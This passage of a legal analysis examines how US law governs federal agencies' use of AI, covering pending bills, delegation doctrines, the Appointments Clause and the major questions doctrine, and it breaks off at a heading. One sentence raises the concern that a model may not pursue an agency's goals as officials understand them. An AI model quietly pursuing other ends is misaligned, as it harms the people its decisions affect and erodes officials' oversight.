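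The bill would also have required a public charter for each system that was high-risk or used records about individuals. The charter would have listed the system's name and purposes, the office that runs it, and the name and contact details of an official responsible for its outputs. Agencies would have had to submit each charter to the *Federal Register* within 30 days of establishing it. A claimant's lawyer would find this much more useful than an inventory entry. But OMB would have decided which systems count as high-risk, and phrases such as "as necessary and appropriate" qualified many of the duties.

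The committee reported the bill on December 18, 2024, and recommended that the House pass it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

Members of the next Congress introduced narrower or differently organized bills. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a selection of well over a hundred AI bills, of which only the TAKE IT DOWN Act had become law as of August 3, 2026. That act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and does not address how agencies use AI.

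| Bill | What it would do | Status on August 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) | Set government-wide rules on AI governance, procurement and security, alongside research and education programs | Introduced |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act (H.R. 8819) | Direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for agencies' and contractors' use of AI | Introduced |
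| Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act (H.R. 7110, S. 3680) | Require a civil rights office, reporting to Congress on bias, at agencies that use consequential algorithms | Introduced in both houses |
| REAL Act (H.R. 6571) | Make federal officials disclose AI-generated content in their publications | Introduced |
| Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act (H.R. 6361) | Stop a Medicare trial of prior authorization, called WISeR | Introduced |
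| Bill on the Code of Federal Regulations (H.R. 7226, S. 1110) | Order OMB to run a yearly AI review for redundant or outdated rules | Introduced in both houses |
| Arizona border bill (H.R. 9566) | Order Customs and Border Protection to try AI that detects contraband at land crossings | Introduced |
| Consumer Safety Technology Act (H.R. 1770, S. 2766) | Set up a pilot of AI for consumer product safety | Passed the House, July 2025 |
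| SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act (H.R. 8881) | Make the Small Business Administration report yearly on its AI and on how it keeps people involved in decisions | Passed the House, June 2026 |

The American Leadership in AI Act comes closest to a general statute. It combines more than 20 proposals from a bipartisan House task force. According to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, it would require every major agency to have a chief AI officer, publish its AI uses and meet technical standards when it buys AI. A council of these officers would monitor deployed systems, and agencies could ban unsafe uses through the council. The publication requirement would matter because the current statutory duty is due to lapse. But the bill also covers deepfakes, tax credits and school programs, and the House sent it to seven committees.

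Three of the bills in the table would order or set up a particular AI project, so Congress can evidently write a law about one government system. The Medicare bill would instead stop a program that the executive branch had chosen to test. Members who object to a deployment now have to pass a bill like that one to stop it, whereas under O'Keefe's scheme the president would need Congress to pass a bill before deploying a system. Any of these bills that have not become law will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

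### Gridlock

The obvious objection to O'Keefe's plan is that Congress is too slow and divided to approve anything, so the ban would stay in place. The record of these bills supports the objection. The Consumer Safety Technology Act, which would only set up a pilot to do things like track injuries and look for recalled products on sale, passed the House in July 2025 but had not become law more than a year later. A system for criminal investigations would be far more controversial. AI companies also replace their models often, so the model inside a system might be out of date by the time Congress approved it.

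O'Keefe's list would at least be short, and most of the high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory would presumably fall outside it. Nothing he suggests listing would cover hospital uses, and Veterans Affairs alone reported nearly half of the high-impact uses. He also points out that Congress has handled this level of detail before. Early Congresses fixed the number of troops and even their daily rations, and Congress still involves itself in major weapons purchases.

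He also proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, or CAIRO, to help members judge technical claims. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment, which studied new technologies until Congress defunded it. Like that office, CAIRO would have permanent experts, but it would divide most of its staff between the majority and minority parties so that each had advisers it trusted. The majority would get more money, with protections for the minority. Staff with security clearances would examine classified systems, run some of their own tests and review tests done by others, and members could try out prototypes in a secure setting. O'Keefe doesn't want Congress to rely on the executive branch's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because Congress would then depend on the branch it is supposed to check.

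CAIRO would help answer the objection that members don't understand AI, but would do little about gridlock, because members can understand a system and still refuse to vote for it. O'Keefe himself doubts that new resources would wake Congress from its "current slumber".

Friedman's point about defaults is a better reply to the objection that Congress is gridlocked. When agencies may do whatever Congress hasn't forbidden, a president who likes the current arrangement only has to wait. Under a ban that only Congress can lift, the president needs a bill and so has a reason to accept conditions. The risk is that negotiations fail and agencies go without tools that would have caught criminals.

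A president whose party controls both houses might also get an approval without much scrutiny, and the danger of AI being used against political opponents is probably greatest then. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, which gives the minority some leverage. But Congress could include an approval in the annual defense bill or a spending law, as it did with both existing AI statutes.

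General rules have a major practical advantage because Congress needs to act only once. So far, that hasn't been enough to get them passed. If Congress doesn't pass them, agencies carry on as before, so opponents face little pressure.

### Loopholes

O'Keefe objects to relying on general rules because they will miss things. This objection is strong against rules about a system's design, since nobody in Congress can predict how agencies will build AI in five years. It is weaker against rules about procedure, because a duty to test a system before use, or to give a claimant a human review, doesn't depend on knowing what the system will look like.

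Procedural rules have two weaknesses, though. First, agencies usually decide which of their own systems the rules cover. Homeland Security has used that discretion to keep dozens of systems out of the high-impact category, and a statute that left agencies the same discretion would make the same result likely. Second, notice and appeal do little for people under investigation, because an agency can't tell suspects that a model has flagged them without compromising the investigation. Testing and outside audits could still catch a system that singles out the president's critics, provided the auditors see how the agency uses it.

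O'Keefe's scheme also has a loophole, the exception for narrow AI. Under his definition, Congress would probably have pre-approved both ICE's Hurricane Score, which did one small task, and the fraud predictor at the Securities and Exchange Commission. He recognizes that an agency could also run a real operation and call it testing, but he considers this a manageable drafting problem. An agency would presumably be the first to judge whether its own system was narrow or still in testing, so the ban, like the general rules, would depend on agencies classifying their own systems.

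The two approaches also protect different people. O'Keefe's suggested list leaves out the denial of benefits, so it wouldn't protect benefit claimants. He doesn't see approval as a substitute for general rules, and he calls bright-line rules on how agencies buy and use AI "crucial". But he disagrees with people who think such rules would be enough for police, prosecutors and domestic intelligence.

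## Whether an AI system is a tool or a delegate

Federal law limits how officials may delegate power. Congress can't give its legislative power to an agency, an agency head can't hand every decision to an outsider, and only people appointed in certain ways may hold the most important executive posts. These limits restrict an agency's use of AI if the system is like a deputy, but hardly at all if it is like a calculator.

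Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, accept that such systems are technically tools but argue that they are more than calculators, because agencies use them to allocate benefits and process immigration claims, which are "acts of governance and ruling". They conclude that the people subject to a system must authorize it through their representatives. Their theory draws on early modern Protestant political thought, and few judges are likely to adopt all of it. Still, courts already take a similar approach to people, looking at the work someone does and not only the job title to decide whether that person holds federal power.

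### What Congress may hand over

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to give that power away. Congress may still leave agencies broad discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them, a test the Supreme Court adopted in 1928. Congress must make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of the agency's authority. This test is easy to satisfy. The Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the latest major case.

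The Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidizes telecommunications service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications carriers pay into the fund, and every quarter the FCC sets the share of revenue they must pay, which was 25.2 percent at the start of 2022. Consumers' Research, the group that sued, argued that Congress had given the FCC an unlimited power to tax, because the statute contained no cap or rate.

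Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, disagreed. Congress had told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for the subsidies, which ruled out collecting more or less than that, and had specified who could benefit and what kinds of service qualified. Congress had also called universal service an "evolving level" of service, which the challengers read as letting the FCC redefine the program at will. Kagan thought the phrase was a sensible response to changing technology, since a program that promised a landline in every home would have become obsolete.

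This reasoning helps agencies that use AI, because it lets Congress set a program's goals and limits without specifying the technology. The test applies to the statute Congress enacted, so an agency's choice of software doesn't change the result. The Social Security Act defines disability as an inability to do substantial work because of a medical condition expected to last at least a year or end in death. That definition can guide a model as well as an examiner. But the Court expects more guidance where Congress grants a broader power, which could matter if Congress let one AI system work across many agencies.

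Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the majority and added that other rules now ease the worry about broad delegations. He cited the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization for action of vast economic or political significance, and the end of Chevron deference.

A separate rule stops Congress and agencies from giving government power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which an agency could approve, reject or change.

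The FCC's fund raised this issue too, because a private nonprofit company forecasts what the subsidies will cost. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the forecasts. The Court held that a private party may make recommendations if they can't take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Kagan pointed out that a low rejection rate is hard to interpret. It could mean the FCC wasn't paying attention, but former commissioners explained that the company shared its projections informally before submitting them and that detailed rules left little to argue about. The Court also rejected the lower court's theory that two lawful delegations could add up to an unlawful one.

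An agency that approves nearly everything its AI vendor's system recommends would certainly cite that passage. But the FCC has controls over the company that an agency may lack over a model. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC what to do when a rule is unclear. Anyone it harms can have the FCC consider the matter from scratch. When a rule is unclear, a language model may choose an interpretation and continue, unless the agency has designed the system to stop and ask.

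### Deputies and outsiders

A delegation that the Constitution allows may still violate a statute. Subdelegation occurs when an official passes on a power that a statute gave them. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). Congress had told the FCC to decide which parts of their networks established phone companies must share with new competitors. The FCC let state utility commissions make many of these decisions, market by market, and argued that an agency may pass on its powers unless Congress has forbidden it.

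Judge Stephen Williams called this a misreading of the cases. Courts presume that an official may delegate a power to a subordinate federal officer or agency unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise. To delegate to an outside body, including a state government, an agency needs affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. Williams reasoned that an agency clearly remains responsible for what its subordinates do, while giving decisions to outsiders blurs that responsibility and adds to the risk of "policy drift", in which the outsiders pursue their own goals. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, credits the opinion with bringing order to cases that had looked to him, as a law clerk, like a "confusing mess".

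An agency may still get some kinds of outside help without Congress's express permission. It can make its approval depend on another body's decision if the two decisions are reasonably connected, as when a national seashore required drivers to hold a permit from the neighboring town. It can have outsiders collect facts. It can also take advice, as long as it makes the final decision itself and doesn't "rubber-stamp" what the advisers propose.

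A model that an agency buys doesn't fit neatly into either of the court's categories. It isn't a federal officer, so the presumption in favor of subordinates doesn't literally cover it, and the company that built it is an outsider. Many federal systems come from outsiders. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman report that, of the 1,134 uses in the 2024 inventory with information about development, 42 percent came from commercial suppliers and another 18 percent combined public and private work.

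The best approach is probably to look at who makes the choices that settle people's cases. If an agency buys a general-purpose language model, writes the instructions, runs its own tests and sets the threshold for sending a case to a human, the vendor has supplied equipment, much as a computer manufacturer does. But a vendor that chooses the training data, defines "high risk" and updates the model without consulting the agency is doing roughly what the state commissions did when the FCC let them define markets and apply its general standard. The D.C. Circuit refused to treat the commissions' role as mere fact-finding. It contrasted that role with a contractor's surveys of residential treatment centers, where the contractor passed on its results and the federal agency decided which centers to certify.

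The D.C. Circuit's warning about rubber-stamping is hard to reconcile with *Consumers' Research*, but courts could do so because the Supreme Court decided what the Constitution allows, and Congress may have wanted an official to give a decision more attention than the Constitution requires. The warning also wasn't essential to the 2004 decision, because the state commissions' rulings could take effect without FCC approval. An agency could therefore reasonably argue that its signature is enough under both decisions.

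### Officers of the United States

Under the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, the president appoints officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress can let the president alone, the courts or department heads appoint lower-ranking officers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026), an officer holds a continuing position established by law and exercises "significant authority". Everyone else is an employee. In *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the commission's administrative law judges were officers, partly because they issued decisions with factual findings, legal conclusions and remedies.

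Software can't hold an office, so nobody is likely to win a case by arguing that the president should have appointed a model. A more plausible argument is that when a model does an officer's work, no properly appointed person is doing it. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) gives some idea of what counts as an officer's work. The Court found that the Federal Election Commission didn't need officers to investigate and gather information, but did need them to sue people, make rules and determine who was eligible for funds. An ordinary employee may therefore do the work of a model that ranks tips for investigators, but not the work of a system that decides by itself whom to sue.

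Agencies have a good answer in most cases, because employees already do much powerful work on behalf of officers. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, explained in *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) that line prosecutors and law enforcement agents need no special appointment because they exercise their superiors' power with constrained discretion. The office also concluded that the Appointments Clause doesn't apply to entities outside the federal government, so if a private company runs the model, a court would turn to the rule against private delegation.

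Scholars and justices disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Feinstein and Nou have argued that agencies violate the clause when they delegate officer-level tasks to civil servants. Gelblum (2024) replies that the clause doesn't apply when the civil servant is merely an agent of a properly appointed officer who is still in the job. An agency that uses AI could benefit from this argument only if an officer is actually in charge of the system. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch favor a much broader definition of officer, which would cover every federal civil official responsible for an ongoing statutory duty. Under that definition, many people who supervise AI systems might need appointments.

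### Thermometers and agents

An agency that can show its model is only an instrument avoids all of these doctrines. Coglianese and Lehr made this argument in detail in 2017, when no court had directly addressed the question. Food and Drug Administration officials who use a thermometer to work out how cold to keep fish haven't delegated any power to it. Coglianese and Lehr also relied on *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004). The FCC had used audience figures from a private company, Arbitron, to apply its limits on how many local radio stations one company could own. An appeals court found no improper delegation, because Arbitron only measured the market and the FCC still judged whether a combination of stations served the public interest.

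They gave two more reasons why courts shouldn't treat a machine like a private delegate. The coal producers of 1936 had their own interests, while an algorithm optimizes whatever goal officials specify. Officials also stay in control, since they define the options and can reject an output or switch the system off. Coglianese and Lehr even thought machine learning suited the intelligible-principle test particularly well, because a developer must give a learning algorithm an objective function, a mathematical statement of what to maximize. That is far more precise than "the public interest", which courts have accepted as a guide for agencies.

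But the systems they described predicted an outcome or chose among options that people had written. They said that algorithms couldn't craft the content of a rule from scratch, and they doubted that software could write the more nuanced parts of a rule document. Language models can now draft both. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) distinguishes language models from earlier classifiers because language models can do the research, analysis and writing that make up governance. The paper is mainly about how people should govern AI, but the same difference matters inside a federal agency.

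An agency might instruct an AI agent to reduce overpayments in a benefits program. The agent would pick the records to search, judge which discrepancies matter, choose whom to contact and draft the letters. Two competent investigators might make these choices quite differently, so officials can't check them the way they can check one thermometer against another.

The argument about objective functions is weaker for these systems too. Developers train a general-purpose model on broad objectives, such as predicting text, and the agency then directs it in ordinary English. Such an instruction can still be an intelligible principle, as it would be for an employee, but it lacks the mathematical precision that impressed Coglianese and Lehr. The agency also can't assume the model will pursue the goal as officials understand it. Caputo warns that people who use AI for governance may be unable to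 tell whether it serves their interests.

The argument from control is stronger. If an official can see what an agent proposes, understand it and refuse it, the official still makes the final decision. Coglianese and Lehr admitted that officials may be able to correct a very fast system only after it has acted, but thought this would be legal in most cases. Relying on later correction seems harder to defend when the system has already stopped somebody's income. Coglianese and Lehr also suggested that courts might look more closely at a system if only junior staff had set its goals.

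*Loper Bright* has since undercut their claim that judges would defer to an agency that read its statute as allowing machine learning, but their main argument doesn't depend on deference. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) maintained that administrative law could accommodate automation, and that responsible use of machine learning might improve on current practice in expertise and democratic accountability.

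### When Congress names who decides

Statutes often give a power to "the Secretary" or "the Administrator". Coglianese and Lehr think this wording generally doesn't prevent the use of AI, because a named official may rely on instruments and aides as long as the official can override them. But Congress can be stricter. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Supreme Court considered a wiretap law that let the attorney general, or an assistant attorney general whom he had specially designated, authorize wiretap applications. The attorney general's executive assistant had approved one. The Court excluded the evidence from the wiretap because Congress had meant to confine the decision to the officials it named. Under a statute like that, an agency could hardly give the decision to an AI system.

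Congress has occasionally dealt with automation directly. Under section 6751(b) of the tax code, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can't assess most penalties unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who first determined the penalty has personally approved it in writing. Congress exempted any penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court applied the exemption to a penalty that an IRS computer program determined without a human examiner. The IRS therefore needs less approval when fewer people are involved. That makes sense for arithmetic, but it would make much less sense for a model that judged whether a taxpayer had been careless, and "calculated" doesn't naturally describe that kind of judgment.

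The exemption shows that Congress can excuse automated decisions from a rule requiring human approval when it wants to. When Congress requires an official's personal approval and includes no such exemption, a court would probably conclude that a person has to give it. But automation isn't unlawful just because a statute doesn't mention it. The IRS needed an exemption only because the same section required a supervisor's signature, and most statutes that assign a task to a Secretary have no such requirement.

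When a statute doesn't mention AI, a court's reading of that silence depends largely on how it classifies the system. Under *U.S. Telecom*, an official may pass a decision to a federal subordinate when the statute is silent, but not to an outside company. If the model is only a tool, there is no delegation for Congress to authorize. Lawyers on both sides will therefore spend much of their effort arguing over whether the model is a tool, a subordinate or an outsider, because the answer may decide the case.

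### Disability claims signed in batches

Suppose the Social Security Administration used a model to read new disability claims and write a decision on each, with reasons. An official receives a list of 200 names, each marked "allow" or "deny", and signs for all of them in ten minutes, or three seconds per claimant. The official can open any file and change the result but rarely does. Such a system would be tempting because the agency received more than 2.5 million disability claims in 2016, according to Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman.

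The agency's use of the model passes the intelligible-principle test, because Congress defined disability and the model applies the same definition an examiner would. If a private company runs the model, the agency can rely on *Consumers' Research*, since no decision takes effect until an official signs it. A claimant's lawyer would reply that the FCC received its forecasts with supporting documents at least a month before each quarter, which gave it time to find mistakes. The agency would probably still win, because the Court relied so heavily on the FCC's power to reject the forecasts.

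The agency would probably also win under the Appointments Clause. People who are not federal officers already make the first decision on disability claims, most of them in state agencies. On appeal, an administrative law judge might sign the model's drafts without reading them, but the judge would still be the appointed officer. The clause governs how officers are appointed, so it gives little basis for challenging one who does the job badly.

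Subdelegation is a more serious problem. The Social Security Act lets state agencies make initial disability determinations, the kind of express permission that the FCC lacked in 2004. Congress gave no similar permission for a software company. If a court sees the model's output as an outsider's advice, it could apply the D.C. Circuit's rule against rubber-stamping. The D.C. Circuit also warned that vague claims of final reviewing authority won't save an unlawful subdelegation. That warning would probably apply to an official who approves decisions about 200 people with one signature in ten minutes.

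The claimant would have trouble proving that nobody read the file, because *Morgan* usually prevents lawyers from questioning officials about how they reached a decision. Computer logs showing how long each file was open might be better evidence.

The model acts as a measuring instrument in only part of its work, such as extracting a lung-capacity result from a medical record. Deciding whether a 55-year-old warehouse worker with that result could do some other job takes judgment.

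The clearest obstacle is the Social Security Act, which requires the agency to make every reasonable effort to ensure that a qualified doctor has completed the medical part of the review before an initial determination. In cases of mental impairment, the reviewer must be a psychiatrist or psychologist. Congress extended the requirement to physical impairments in the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015, five years after the agency began letting examiners grant claims without a medical expert if its model had flagged them. An official with no medical training can't satisfy that requirement by signing a list, and a doctor who spent three seconds on a file would have difficulty showing that they had completed a review.

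The agency could fix most of this without a new statute. A doctor could review each file alongside the model's draft, and an official could read every proposed denial before signing it. But the agency would then lose most of the time the batches were supposed to save.

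## Whether the major questions doctrine reaches the government's own use of AI

Unlike most of the law on delegation, which concerns who makes a decision, the major questions doctrine concerns how much power an agency claims. It requires clear authorization from Congress for the largest claims, so a plausible reading of a general statute isn't enough. If the doctrine covers the government's own use of AI, some deployments may already need something close to explicit authorization. But nearly all the cases concern rules that bind private parties, and the Supreme Court has never applied the doctrine to an agency's choice of software.

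### How the doctrine works

The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit pollution from existing power plants according to the "best system of emission reduction". EPA had always based such limits on ways a plant could run more cleanly. Its 2015 plan based them partly on replacing coal power with gas, wind and solar, and EPA expected coal's share of the country's electricity to fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030. The Supreme Court suspended the plan before it took effect and later ruled 6 to 3 that Congress had not authorized it.

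Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the word "system" could cover a switch between fuels, but he doubted that Congress would have decided the future of coal with such a vague word. EPA had relied on a rarely used part of an old statute, compliance would have cost billions of dollars, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar program. The Court also considered what else EPA's reading would allow, such as forcing coal plants to close, though EPA had not gone that far.

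The Supreme Court has never set a threshold for what counts as major. It has applied the doctrine to a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt and to a vaccine-or-test rule that covered 84 million workers. Public controversy can matter as well as money. In 2006 the Court refused to let the attorney general stop doctors from prescribing drugs for assisted suicide, partly because the public was seriously debating the practice.

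In his dissent in the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, Justice Kavanaugh listed four factors the Court has used to decide whether authorization is clear: whether the agency claims a new power under an old statute, how officials read the statute in the past, whether the subject matches the agency's expertise, and whether the agency relies on vague or obscure wording. Justice Gorsuch, who voted the other way, accepted these as useful clues but not as a checklist.

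Both agreed that Congress needn't use any particular words. In 2022 the Court upheld a vaccine requirement for health care workers under a statute that mentioned safety but not vaccines, partly because the government already regulated those workers' safety practices. So Congress could probably authorize a major AI system without using the term "artificial intelligence", as long as it clearly described what the system would do.

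### Competing explanations

The justices who support the doctrine disagree about why it exists, and the reason affects how far it extends. Gorsuch thinks it protects Congress's power to make laws. He argues that officials have an incentive to find new powers in old laws, and that once a court accepts their reading, Congress can hardly take the power back because the president can veto the bill. He compares officials to agents who act for someone else. Common-law courts required such agents to show express permission for anything extraordinary.

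One of Gorsuch's examples is *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), in which an English court ruled that the Secretary of State had no authority to order the seizure of an author's papers. According to one report of the case, Lord Camden expected the law to be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant". Because *Entick* concerned an investigation, not a regulation, his account could plausibly cover the methods an agency uses to look for crimes.

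Justice Barrett thinks the doctrine is just part of reading a statute sensibly. A parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the kids have fun probably hasn't approved two days at an amusement park. Similarly, a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself. Justice Gorsuch replies that the trip would be fun, and that people object only because the babysitter is using someone else's authority.

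Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, prefers not to use the doctrine. She reads a grant of power in context, using common sense about how Congress usually delegates. She has complained that in earlier cases the Court used the doctrine to override the best reading of a statute.

Levin (2024) argues in *The Major Questions Doctrine* that the Court's reasons for the doctrine fail on their own terms. When the Court ruled in 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration couldn't regulate tobacco, it treated the importance of the question as one of several reasons to doubt that Congress had left it to the agency. The Court later turned this into a presumption against agencies and, in Levin's view, hid the change by overstating what the earlier cases had held.

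He also argues that the constitutional reasons can't explain why the presumption applies only to major questions. If the aim is to stop agencies from making law, the presumption should apply to small matters too. He thinks the justices expect too much of a polarized Congress, which often can't settle pressing problems. He wants the Court to apply the doctrine narrowly, which would weigh against extending it to the government's own use of AI.

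Gorsuch answers the historical point with older cases, including an 1897 decision that denied a federal commission the power to set railroad rates. He thinks the Court neglected the rule only while it was deferring to agencies under *Chevron*. Barrett reads the same railroad cases as ordinary statutory interpretation. Gorsuch's reply about Congress is that the Constitution deliberately makes legislation slow, so that laws have broad support and last.

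Levin's point about the line between major and minor questions is harder to answer. Lord Camden's formula needs no such line because it requires clearer authorization as the power grows, but the modern Court asks for clear authorization only for major questions. The line would be especially hard to draw for AI, since the same model could be trivial in one office and very important if every agency used it.

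### The tariff decision

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" imports. In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs, including at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners and, at one point, a total of 145 percent on most Chinese goods. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the act doesn't authorize tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine.

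| Justices | Did the act authorize the tariffs? | Did the doctrine apply to the president? | Did it apply in foreign affairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Yes | Yes, at least to tariffs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Did not use the doctrine | Did not use the doctrine |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Did not exempt him, but found clear authorization | No |

Some lower-court judges had thought that the doctrine binds agencies but not the president, who answers directly to voters. Roberts applied it to the president. Kavanaugh also treated the tariffs as a major action and considered the usual factors, though he thought the statute was clear enough to authorize them. An executive order directing agencies to deploy an AI system therefore probably won't be exempt from the doctrine just because a president signed it.

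Whether the doctrine applies to foreign affairs is less settled. Kavanaugh argued that the Court had never applied it there, because Congress deliberately gives presidents flexibility abroad. He counted at most three justices who would apply it and six who wouldn't, including the three who reject the doctrine altogether, and he called the question open.

Gorsuch proposed a narrower exception for cases in which the Constitution gives the president independent power. He pointed out that climate change and the Covid-19 pandemic also cross borders, so an exception for anything that involves foreign countries could exempt much of what the doctrine covers. On either view, the doctrine would apply weakly or not at all to AI for military operations abroad.

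Gorsuch's exception could also help a president who reorganizes office work around AI, because supervising the executive branch is arguably part of the president's own constitutional power. It would help much less if the AI searched private records, since agencies usually need a statute to get those records.

Another part of Roberts's opinion, which all six justices in the majority joined, bears on the distinction between powers and means. The government argued that a president who can block imports can also take the milder step of taxing them. Kavanaugh thought it made little sense that a president could stop all imports from China but not charge a $1 tariff. Roberts answered that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree", because they are taxes, and whenever Congress had granted the power to impose them, it had done so explicitly and with limits.

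An agency therefore can't assume that a statute authorizes every milder way of reaching the same goal. But this argument is hard to apply to AI, because the Constitution gives Congress a separate power to tax, whereas an agency that uses a machine to analyze its files is still doing the same task.

### The government as buyer and lender

In September 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to include a requirement in their contracts that contractors' workers be vaccinated against Covid-19. He relied on a 1949 law that lets a president set policies for an economical and efficient purchasing system, and his lawyers argued that vaccinated workers would miss less work. Companies with federal contracts employ about a fifth of American workers.

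The Fifth Circuit ruled against the order in *Louisiana v. Biden* in December 2022. Two of the three judges applied the major questions doctrine because the order used contracts to control the medical decisions of individual employees. They wrote that the government's theory would let a president make contractors' employees lose weight because obesity leads to absences. The Sixth and Eleventh Circuits also ruled for the states that had sued.

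The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in April 2023, in *Mayes v. Biden*. It held that the doctrine doesn't apply to presidents, and that in any case the president was setting terms as a customer rather than regulating. Biden revoked the mandate the next month. The Ninth Circuit then vacated its decision as moot, and the Supreme Court never settled the disagreement.

*Learning Resources* undercuts the Ninth Circuit's first reason but not its second. An agency that buys AI for its own staff looks even more like an ordinary customer than Biden did, because it isn't trying to control how the seller's employees live, so the Fifth Circuit's objection would hardly apply.

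The major questions doctrine can apply to more than commands addressed to the public. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Secretary of Education had power to "waive or modify" the rules of the student loan programs in an emergency. He used it to forgive money that borrowers owed the government, and the Court still required clear authorization. That decision makes it hard to argue that the doctrine never applies to the government's own property. But the case involved $430 billion, far more than any agency is likely to spend on a chatbot.

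### From rules to enforcement

An AI system that looks for lawbreakers doesn't issue rules, so its opponents would need the doctrine to cover enforcement too. Missouri's solicitor general argues that it does in *Agency Enforcement Proceedings and the Major Questions Doctrine* (Capozzi, 2026), because agencies can change the law through the cases they bring. His main example is cryptocurrency. In 2021 the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission told a House committee that only Congress could really address crypto exchanges. The commission later sued crypto companies under securities laws from the 1930s. Capozzi argues that if regulating the whole industry through a rule would raise a major question, doing it through a lawsuit does too.

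Some precedent supports him. The 1897 railroad case began when the commission went to court to enforce its rates, and *Kent v. Dulles*, the passport case that Friedman and Ponomarenko also rely on, concerned a decision about one man. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit cited the doctrine when it overturned a labor board decision that barred Tesla from requiring workers to wear company uniforms instead of union shirts.

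Todd Phillips and Beau Baumann argue the opposite, that enforcement is less major than rulemaking because agencies proceed one case at a time under the supervision of judges. A federal judge in Idaho took a similar view in 2023 in the Federal Trade Commission's suit against the data broker Kochava. Capozzi replies that judges supervise rules as well, and that the Supreme Court looks at the whole power an agency claims, not only the case before it.

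His reasoning covers only part of what a challenge to the government's use of AI would need. In his cases, agencies claimed new powers over private parties or read new duties into old statutes. An AI system that finds people who are breaking a well-established law doesn't change anyone's legal duties, even if it finds ten times as many as before. His point about scope is more useful to challengers. An agency defending a small pilot would also have to defend its reading of the statute for the full-scale version.

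### The phone records case

The closest precedent for a government technology program is *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), although the Second Circuit didn't describe it as a major questions case. The case concerned the NSA phone records program that Snowden disclosed, which from 2006 relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, an amendment to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The records covered the numbers, time and length of each call but not what people said. Phone companies handed over new records every day under secret court orders. Analysts with reasonable suspicion about a number could search the database for its contacts, and then the contacts of those contacts.

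Section 215 let the government obtain "any tangible things" if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorized investigation. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, sued days after the disclosure, and a district judge dismissed the case. On appeal, the government argued that the whole collection was relevant because investigators couldn't find hidden connections without a complete set of records.

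Judge Gerard Lynch, writing for the Second Circuit, rejected this reading. The government hadn't tied the records to any particular investigation, and wanted to keep them in case they became useful in a future one. By the same logic, Lynch wrote, it could collect everyone's financial records, medical records and email metadata. He expected Congress to make such a momentous decision only after substantial debate and in "unmistakable language". He also cited the Supreme Court's remark that Congress doesn't "hide elephants in mouseholes", which courts often quote in major questions cases.

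The government also argued that Congress had approved the program by renewing section 215 in 2010 and 2011, after the program began. Lynch disagreed because the program was secret and many members didn't know how the government was reading the statute. Agencies could make a similar argument about AI, and the AI inventories they now publish make it easier to argue that Congress knows what they are doing. But an inventory entry that leaves out a system's purpose or scale would be weak evidence that Congress had approved the system.

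The court also rejected the argument that people suffer no injury from a search until a human looks at their records. The government's computers searched the entire database every time, and Lynch thought a machine search might be less intrusive but still gave the plaintiffs a right to object. That part of the opinion would help people challenge an AI system that scans everyone's records and shows officials only a few.

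The Second Circuit didn't order the program to stop, because section 215 was due to expire within weeks. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the government's bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. The expiry date probably did more than the ruling to make Congress act, but after the ruling, renewing section 215 unchanged might not have saved the program.

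*Clapper* has limits as a precedent for AI. The government was forcing companies to hand over records, whereas an agency might run a model on files it already has. The statute also required the records to be "relevant", a limit the court could enforce, and many organic statutes have no similar limit. Kavanaugh's view of foreign affairs would also favor the government in a case about foreign terrorism, although the Second Circuit was clearly troubled by how much the program collected about Americans.

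### An office assistant and a crime-screening system

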